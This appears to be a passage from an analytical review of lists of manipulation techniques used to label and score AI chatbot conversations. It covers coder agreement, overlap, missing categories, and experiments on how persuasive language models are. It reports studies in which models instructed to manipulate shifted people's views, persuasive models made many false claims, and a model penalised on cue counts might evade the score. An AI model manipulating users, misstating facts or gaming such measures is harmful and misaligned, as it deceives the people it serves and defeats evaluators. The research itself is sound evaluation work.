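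The study also measured whether people changed their minds and assigned them to conditions at random, so it is better evidence about effects than the charity conversations. Among people who started out against the side being argued in the public policy task, about 49 percent switched after talking to the model with manipulative instructions, about 46 percent after talking to the model without them, and about 31 percent after reading the cards. The first two figures didn't differ significantly, even though the instructed model used cues more than three times as often.

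The manipulative instructions did make a difference in the food supplement task, where 55 percent of people switched with the instructions and 41 percent without. But the judge had labelled only the policy conversations, so the study can't link this difference to particular cues. The instructions may also have changed other things about how the model argued.

In the policy conversations, appeals to guilt and fear were associated with less change in the direction the model argued for, while maligning others and sowing doubt about the environment were associated with more. The guilt result resembles the one from the charity conversations and has the same weakness. A model may turn to guilt when it meets resistance, just as a person might. The researchers also didn't correct these correlations for how many they tested, so some could be chance findings.

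### Which lists draw on compliance-gaining research

Of the AI lists, the one by Petrova and colleagues is most directly connected to Marwell and Schmitt's 1967 strategies, which were among its sources. Babel and colleagues knew of the robot experiment with compliance-gaining strategies but drew their own fifteen from a wider range of sources. The other lists used a similar method, arrived at in different ways.

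| List | Main sources | Categories | Agreement | Link to compliance-gaining research |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xuewei Wang and colleagues | Persuasion theory and ten conversations | 10 | Alpha above 0.70 | Includes *foot-in-the-door*, but doesn't cite Marwell and Schmitt |
| Chen and Yang | Earlier computational studies and psychology | 8 | Kappa 0.538 to 0.623 | None among the sources given for the eight strategies |
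| Yuxin Wang and colleagues | Simon's work on manipulation | 11 techniques | Kappa 0.596, for whether there is manipulation | None among the sources given for the techniques |
| Akbulut and colleagues | The 2024 mechanisms and expert advice | 8 | Alpha 0.15 between experts and the judge on hard cases | Cites a compliance-gaining textbook to define persuasion |
| Petrova and colleagues | The 1967 list, Cialdini and others | 41 | Kappa 0.38 to 0.54 between models | Starts from Marwell and Schmitt |

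The agreement figures can't be used to rank the lists. The 2019 coders had discussed their disagreements first, the film coders' figure is for a yes-or-no question, and the DeepMind figure comes from deliberately difficult cases. A list of 41 strategies also gives coders many more ways to disagree than a list of eight.

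## What the critiques imply for AI manipulation lists

Critics of the older lists asked whether they worked as classifications. People usually use AI manipulation lists to label conversations, score models or write rules, and a fault that ruins a list for one of these uses may hardly matter for another. Nobody seems to have tested the old criticisms on AI lists separately for each use, so most of the answers have to be inferred from how the lists work, with a few experiments to check them against.

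### When low agreement is the list's fault

Suppose a chatbot selling life insurance writes, "Imagine your children losing the house because you put this off." The message appeals to fear and to guilt about equally. Two coders both see this, but the form allows only one label, so each picks one of the two at random. They will agree half the time. More training won't help, because they already understand the message the same way.

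If a share *s* of the messages fit *k* labels equally well and the rest fit only one, this is the best agreement that perfect coders can expect:

highest expected agreement = 1 − s × (1 − 1/k)

With 40 percent of messages fitting two labels, the limit is 1 − 0.4 × 0.5, or 80 percent.

In an extreme case, a list might have 40 equally common categories in 20 interchangeable pairs, so that every message fits two. Perfect coders who chose at random within each pair would agree on 50 percent of messages. Chance agreement would be 2.5 percent, which gives a kappa of 0.49. The three language models that applied the 41 strategies of Petrova and colleagues had kappas between 0.38 and 0.54, so these figures don't prove that the models understood or misunderstood the categories. The models disagreed most about fine distinctions, such as *rational appeal* and *credibility appeal*, which could mean that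 the categories overlap or that the models read the definitions differently.

Petrova and colleagues also used a setting that makes a language model give nearly the same answer every time, so each model may consistently prefer one twin rather than choose between them at random. Two models with the same preference will agree on messages that fit both twins, which hides the overlap, while two with opposite preferences will disagree on those messages, however well they understand them.

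Letting coders tick every label that fits is a simple way to separate these causes. If two coders each tick both fear and guilt, the categories overlap. If one ticks only fear and the other only guilt, they disagree about the message or the definitions.

Dumitrache, Inel and colleagues (2018), in *CrowdTruth 2.0*, developed measures for this kind of coding. They trace disagreement to the coders, the material or the labels, and warn that an ambiguous set of labels can make good coders look careless. In its simplest form, their measure of how far two coders agree about a message is:

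similarity = labels both ticked / √(labels A ticked × labels B ticked)

If one coder ticks fear and guilt and the other ticks only fear, the similarity is 1/√2, or 0.71. A forced choice would have recorded either full agreement or none. The full method also gives each label a quality score, based on how likely one coder is to tick it when another has. Labels with low scores count for less in assessing the coders, and unreliable coders count for less in assessing the labels. A coder who is alone in noticing something real may therefore look unreliable.

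### Counts and comparisons between models

Overlap between categories can change which technique looks most common. In Petrova and colleagues' main results, the leading persuasive strategy was *rational appeal*, with 928 turns. *Appeal to values* had 543 and *moral appeal* had 521. Merging those two, and merging *rational appeal* with the 45 turns of *logical appeal*, would put the combined values and morals category ahead by 1,064 to 973, with no change in what the persuaders said.

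The choice of coder also matters. Qwen, the main model, put 7.3 percent of turns in the category for framing and presentation, while Mistral put less than 1 percent of the same turns there. A company that used one coder to test its old chatbot and the other to test its new one could report a large change in framing that came entirely from switching coders.

Comparisons between chatbots can go wrong even with a single judge. In a hypothetical example, two chatbots send 100 messages each. Chatbot A sends 20 that appeal to both guilt and fear, and chatbot B sends 12 that appeal only to guilt. If the judge gives each message one label and splits A's 20 evenly, A is counted as using guilt 10 times and B 12 times, even though A used it more often.

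| What the tester counts | Chatbot A | Chatbot B |
|---|---|---|
| Guilt, with one label per message | 10 | 12 |
| Guilt, with every label that fits | 20 | 12 |
| All labels added together | 40 | 12 |
| Messages with at least one label | 20 | 12 |

The first count makes B look more inclined to use guilt, although A used it more often. The third makes A look more than three times as manipulative as B because it counts each of A's messages twice.

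Akbulut and colleagues avoid much of this problem in their main measure, the share of replies with at least one cue. They also show each cue as a share of all the cues found, which still depends on how much the cues overlap. In the example, guilt makes up half of A's labels. If the list also included "alarm", a near-duplicate of fear, guilt would fall to a third without any change in A's messages.

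Counting messages with at least one label doesn't help when a listed technique overlaps with acceptable persuasion. "Smoking could kill you" is a fear appeal on a broad definition and plain information on a narrow one, so a health chatbot's score depends heavily on which definition the judge applies. Rules have the same problem. If a rule bans both guilt trips and scare tactics, it matters little which one the insurance message is, unless the penalty depends on the number of techniques. But whether the message is a scare tactic or a legitimate warning can determine whether it is banned at all.

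### What a low score leaves out

A low score shows that the listed techniques were rare in the conversations tested, but other kinds of manipulation may still have been common. Akbulut and colleagues define manipulation partly as misrepresenting information, but none of their eight cues covers false statements in general, so a chatbot that calmly invented a statistic about bus fares could score zero.

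This gap matters because persuasive chatbots make a lot of false statements. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had language models argue about politics with 76,977 people in Britain, then used another model to check 466,769 factual claims. The checking model rated 19 percent of them as more wrong than right. When one version of OpenAI's GPT-4o was told to concentrate on facts and evidence, only 62 percent of its claims were rated more right than wrong, compared with 78 percent under other instructions.

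The list's incompleteness may also help explain why, in Akbulut and colleagues' policy conversations, the model persuaded about as many people without instructions to manipulate as with them. Its arguments without listed cues may have been fair, or they may have included manipulation that the list doesn't cover. The cue count can't distinguish these possibilities. Akbulut and colleagues conclude that testers should measure cues and effects separately, but they don't suggest that cues missing from the list explain the result.

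The same study also found more cues when the model talked to simulated people than to real ones, probably because the two groups behaved differently. A developer who tests only with agreeable simulated users might therefore get a score that doesn't apply to the public.

Training on the score could make things worse. If a developer penalises a model for the eight cues, the model may become more honest, or it may find another way to get the same result. The score would improve either way.

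When a list lacks a category, researchers labelling data may put messages that belong there in the wrong one. Petrova and colleagues have a label for other non-persuasive remarks, which Qwen used 608 times, but none for other kinds of persuasion. A labeller would therefore have to put a new technique under one of the 41 strategies or mark it as non-persuasive. Studies also differ on what counts as persuasion. The researchers who first labelled these charity conversations in 2019 treated asking whether the target knew the charity as a strategy, but on the new list 792 such turns count as conversation management.

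### Estimating how many techniques are missing

Biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by catching some, marking them, releasing them and seeing how many turn up in a second catch. The same calculation could work for lists. Suppose two teams independently list 16 and 14 manipulation techniques and eight appear on both. The first list contains 8/14, or 57 percent, of the techniques the second team found. If it contains the same share of all techniques, then:

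estimated total = 16 × 14 / 8 = 28

The two lists contain 22 different techniques between them, so about six would be missing from both.

This assumes that the teams worked independently. Suppose the second team copied four of the eight shared techniques from the first list. Without those four, it found ten techniques, four of which were on the first list. The estimate becomes 16 × 10 / 4 = 40, with 18 techniques missing from both lists. Copying increases the overlap between lists, which makes them look more complete than they are. AI lists often draw on the same earlier work, so their agreement is weak evidence that little is missing. Obvious techniques cause a similar error even without copying, since both teams will notice a threat and both may miss something subtle.

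The calculation also requires deciding which techniques are the same. Marwell and Schmitt's list has 16 strategies and Wiseman and Schenck-Hamlin's has 14. Ten of the 14 roughly resemble strategies on the earlier list, which gives an estimate of 22 in all, with two missing from both lists. Only five of those ten kept their names, and counting just these raises the estimate to 45, with 20 missing. *Ingratiation* on the later list covers both *liking* and *pre-giving* on the earlier one, so it isn't clear whether it should count as one match or two. Until the categories have clear boundaries, the estimate will mostly reflect how loosely someone matches them.

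### Labels that contain a verdict

Many labels on AI lists do more than describe a message. *False promise* says that an offer is untrue, *guilt induction* suggests that the target ends up feeling guilty, and "exploiting vulnerability" adds that this is unfair. Suppose a hotel's chatbot writes, "Only two rooms left at this price." Deciding whether this is manipulative involves several questions, each of which needs different evidence:

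| Question | Evidence needed |
|---|---|
| Does the message say that supply is limited? | The transcript |
| Is that true? | The hotel's booking records |
| Did it change what the customer did? | An experiment, or perhaps the customer's own account |
| Was the influence harmful or unfair? | Facts about the customer, and a standard of fairness |

A coder with only the transcript can answer the first question. If the label is "manipulative scarcity", she has to guess the answers to the others, and another coder may guess differently. O'Keefe criticised definitions based on effects for hiding what was in the message, and labels that contain a verdict can do the same.

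The way a list groups techniques can also build in a judgment about which ones are coercive. Petrova and colleagues call guilt induction psychologically manipulative, but they group it with moral appeals because it works through moral obligation. They report that openly coercive strategies (threats, pressure, urgency and scarcity) made up only 0.2 percent of turns, or 26 turns in their table. Moving the 129 guilt turns into this group would raise its total to 155, about six times as many.

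Asking targets which techniques a persuader used doesn't solve the problem. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, compared an AI with professional fundraisers in asking people to give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. The AI's instructions were to follow one strategy, giving concrete facts about what donations achieve. It raised donations by about 21 pence per person, compared with about 7 pence for the fundraisers. Targets also rated the AI higher on all seven mechanisms in the questionnaire, including anticipated regret and pressure to escalate a commitment.

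Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that these ratings may partly reflect a general feeling of having been convinced. If so, a successful persuader will seem to have used every technique on the questionnaire. In the political persuasion studies, the share of a persuader's claims that were false barely correlated (0.05) with whether people thought the persuader had lied. Labels based on the target's impressions would therefore miss much of the deception.

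A label based on effects is also less suitable for scoring a model because it depends on the audience. Akbulut and colleagues found differences in outcomes between India and the two Western countries in 22 of 24 comparisons. The topics differed too, so the audiences may not account for all of this. But if manipulation means changing people's minds in a certain way, the same message could count as manipulation in India but not in the UK.

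Regulators eventually have to decide whether a practice breaks a rule. According to Akbulut and colleagues, Article 5 of the European Union's AI Act bans subliminal techniques and the exploitation of vulnerabilities only where they cause, or are likely to cause, significant harm. They also distinguish *process harm*, which comes from undermining someone's reasoning even if the attempt fails, from *outcome harm*, which occurs when a changed belief or action leaves the person worse off. A regulator concerned with outcome harm needs evidence of what happened to people, which a count of techniques doesn't provide.

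### Counting features of AI messages

The 2025 experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues show what a feature can add to a list of strategies. At the start of each conversation, the researchers randomly gave the model one of eight instructions. These included instructions to concentrate on information, tell stories, appeal to the target's moral values (*moral reframing*) and draw out the target's views before arguing (*deep canvassing*). A basic instruction was only to be as persuasive as possible.

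The information instruction moved people's opinions by 10.60 percentage points, compared with 8.34 for the basic one. Moral reframing and deep canvassing did worse than the basic instruction. These results rank the strategies but don't explain why one beat another, so the researchers also counted the checkable factual claims in each conversation. Instructions that produced more claims were generally more persuasive, by about 0.30 points per extra claim. Across all the models, training methods and instructions, the number of claims accounted for 44 percent of the variation in persuasive effects.

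A count of claims meets O'Keefe's demand for a definition based on the message. It is fairly reliable, since the automated counts correlated at 0.87 with those of professional fact-checkers. It also applies to changes unrelated to strategy. For example, one training method made some models 2.32 points more persuasive and added 1.15 claims per conversation.

However, if each claim is worth 0.30 points, the extra claims would account for only about 0.35 of those 2.32 points. Either the training must have changed something else as well, or the value of a claim varies a great deal. The correlation between claims and persuasion across the eight instructions was also uncertain, with an estimate of 0.76 and a plausible range of 0.05 to 0.99.

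In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025) looked for features that might explain compliance. People took a ten-question quiz while a persuader, either Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet or a person paid for success, argued for a right or wrong answer. Quiz takers chose the answer Claude argued for 67.5 percent of the time and the one the human argued for 59.9 percent of the time.

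The researchers tested five features as possible mediators, meaning steps through which using Claude might have led to more compliance. These were word count, emotional tone, *hedges* such as "maybe", *boosters* such as "deeply", and *maximizers* such as "completely" and "totally". A mediator's contribution is the difference in the feature multiplied by the feature's association with compliance:

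0.15 more on the measure of maximizers × 10.40 points of compliance per unit ≈ 1.5 points

When the researchers tested all five together, only maximizers made a statistically significant contribution, of 1.4 points. Hedges, boosters and tone explained little. Length had a larger estimated contribution, of 4.8 points, but the estimate was very imprecise, ranging from −1.4 to 10.9, so the result doesn't show that length didn't matter.

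Liu and colleagues present the analysis as exploratory. They counted words without considering context, so "I'm not completely sure" would presumably count as a maximizer. They also didn't assign persuaders to use more or fewer maximizers, so the words may accompany some other feature that persuades people. DeepSeek v3, which they tested later, used more maximizers than Claude but was less persuasive overall.

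The 2026 study by Hackenburg and colleagues casts more doubt on the maximizer explanation. Its AI persuaders used fewer maximizers and boosters than the human ones but still persuaded more people, and adjusting for these words didn't reduce the AI advantage. The number of checkable claims was a much better predictor, accounting for 89 percent of the variation in average persuasiveness across 13 groups of persuaders. It was also more strongly associated with persuasion than word count was.

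The researchers then restricted an AI to messages about as short and slow as those of elite debaters. It made about 12 claims per conversation instead of about 37, and it lost its advantage over debaters who had received extra coaching. This is closer to a direct test, but the restriction changed message length, delay and the number of claims together.

The two studies used different tasks, so maximizers might still matter in quizzes. But both counted the same kinds of words, so their disagreement is easy to see. Two studies that report different rates of "esteem" appeals may not disagree, because they may have defined those appeals differently.

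Message features are also a limited guide to compliance gaining, because the political experiments measured opinions rather than actions. Hackenburg and colleagues cite earlier work in which conversations full of information were less effective at getting people to take political action. Counting claims also doesn't show whether persuasion is helpful or harmful. In Liu and colleagues' quiz, people who worked alone got 70.2 percent of answers right, compared with 82.4 percent when Claude argued for the right answers and 55.1 percent when it argued for the wrong ones. A rule against confident language would restrict both kinds of persuasion.

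### Where a flawed list is good enough

Allowing multiple labels per message addresses the overlap criticism well when the aim is to label data. A researcher looking for fear appeals can find them all, including those that also appeal to guilt. Multiple labels also help with scoring if the tester reports each technique separately or counts messages with at least one. But the tester still can't safely add the labels together, and multiple labels don't help with techniques missing from the list.

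A rule that bans specific manipulation techniques doesn't have to list every technique. A ban on fake countdown timers, for example, doesn't need to mention flattery. The criticism that a list is incomplete therefore doesn't apply to such a rule, unless people treat compliance as proof that a system doesn't manipulate anyone. The rule still needs clear definitions, and companies may switch to techniques it doesn't cover. A broader ban is harder to evade, but it leaves more for regulators and courts to interpret.

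A list can also serve as a checklist for testers. Akbulut and colleagues used their cues this way when they instructed a model to manipulate people. Overlap between items is tolerable in a checklist. The eight instructions in the 2025 political experiments overlapped heavily, and one let the model use any of the other strategies, but the researchers still found out which instruction worked best. Gaps are also tolerable if testers try strategies of their own. If they try only the listed strategies and find nothing, they have learned little about the strategies the list leaves out.

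### What list builders could report

Anyone who publishes a list for labelling or scoring could state how its categories differ. For example, if they differ in what the message says will happen, coders would know to ignore tone and truthfulness or record them separately. If the categories differ in several ways, the publisher could say so and allow several labels.

Agreement for each category would also help, because an overall figure can hide a useless label. Suppose two coders check 200 messages for guilt. Each finds it in 20, but they agree on only eight of those. They also agree that 168 messages don't contain it, so their raw agreement is 88 percent. Agreement on guilt itself is much lower:

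agreement on guilt = 2 × 8 / (20 + 20) = 40 percent

Assessing each category takes a reasonable number of examples. The expert who checked Petrova and colleagues' labels reviewed only 100 turns, or fewer than three per label on average. That is a useful check on the list as a whole but provides almost no evidence about any one strategy.

Builders could also report the share of persuasive messages that fit no category. Coders would need an option for "another technique", separate from "no persuasion". Builders could publish the messages coded as "another technique" so that others can judge whether the list needs a new category.

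Finally, builders could report how many messages fit more than one category, so that readers can work out how much agreement was possible with a single label. Seventy percent agreement is disappointing if the maximum was 95 percent, but fairly good if overlap limited it to 75 percent.
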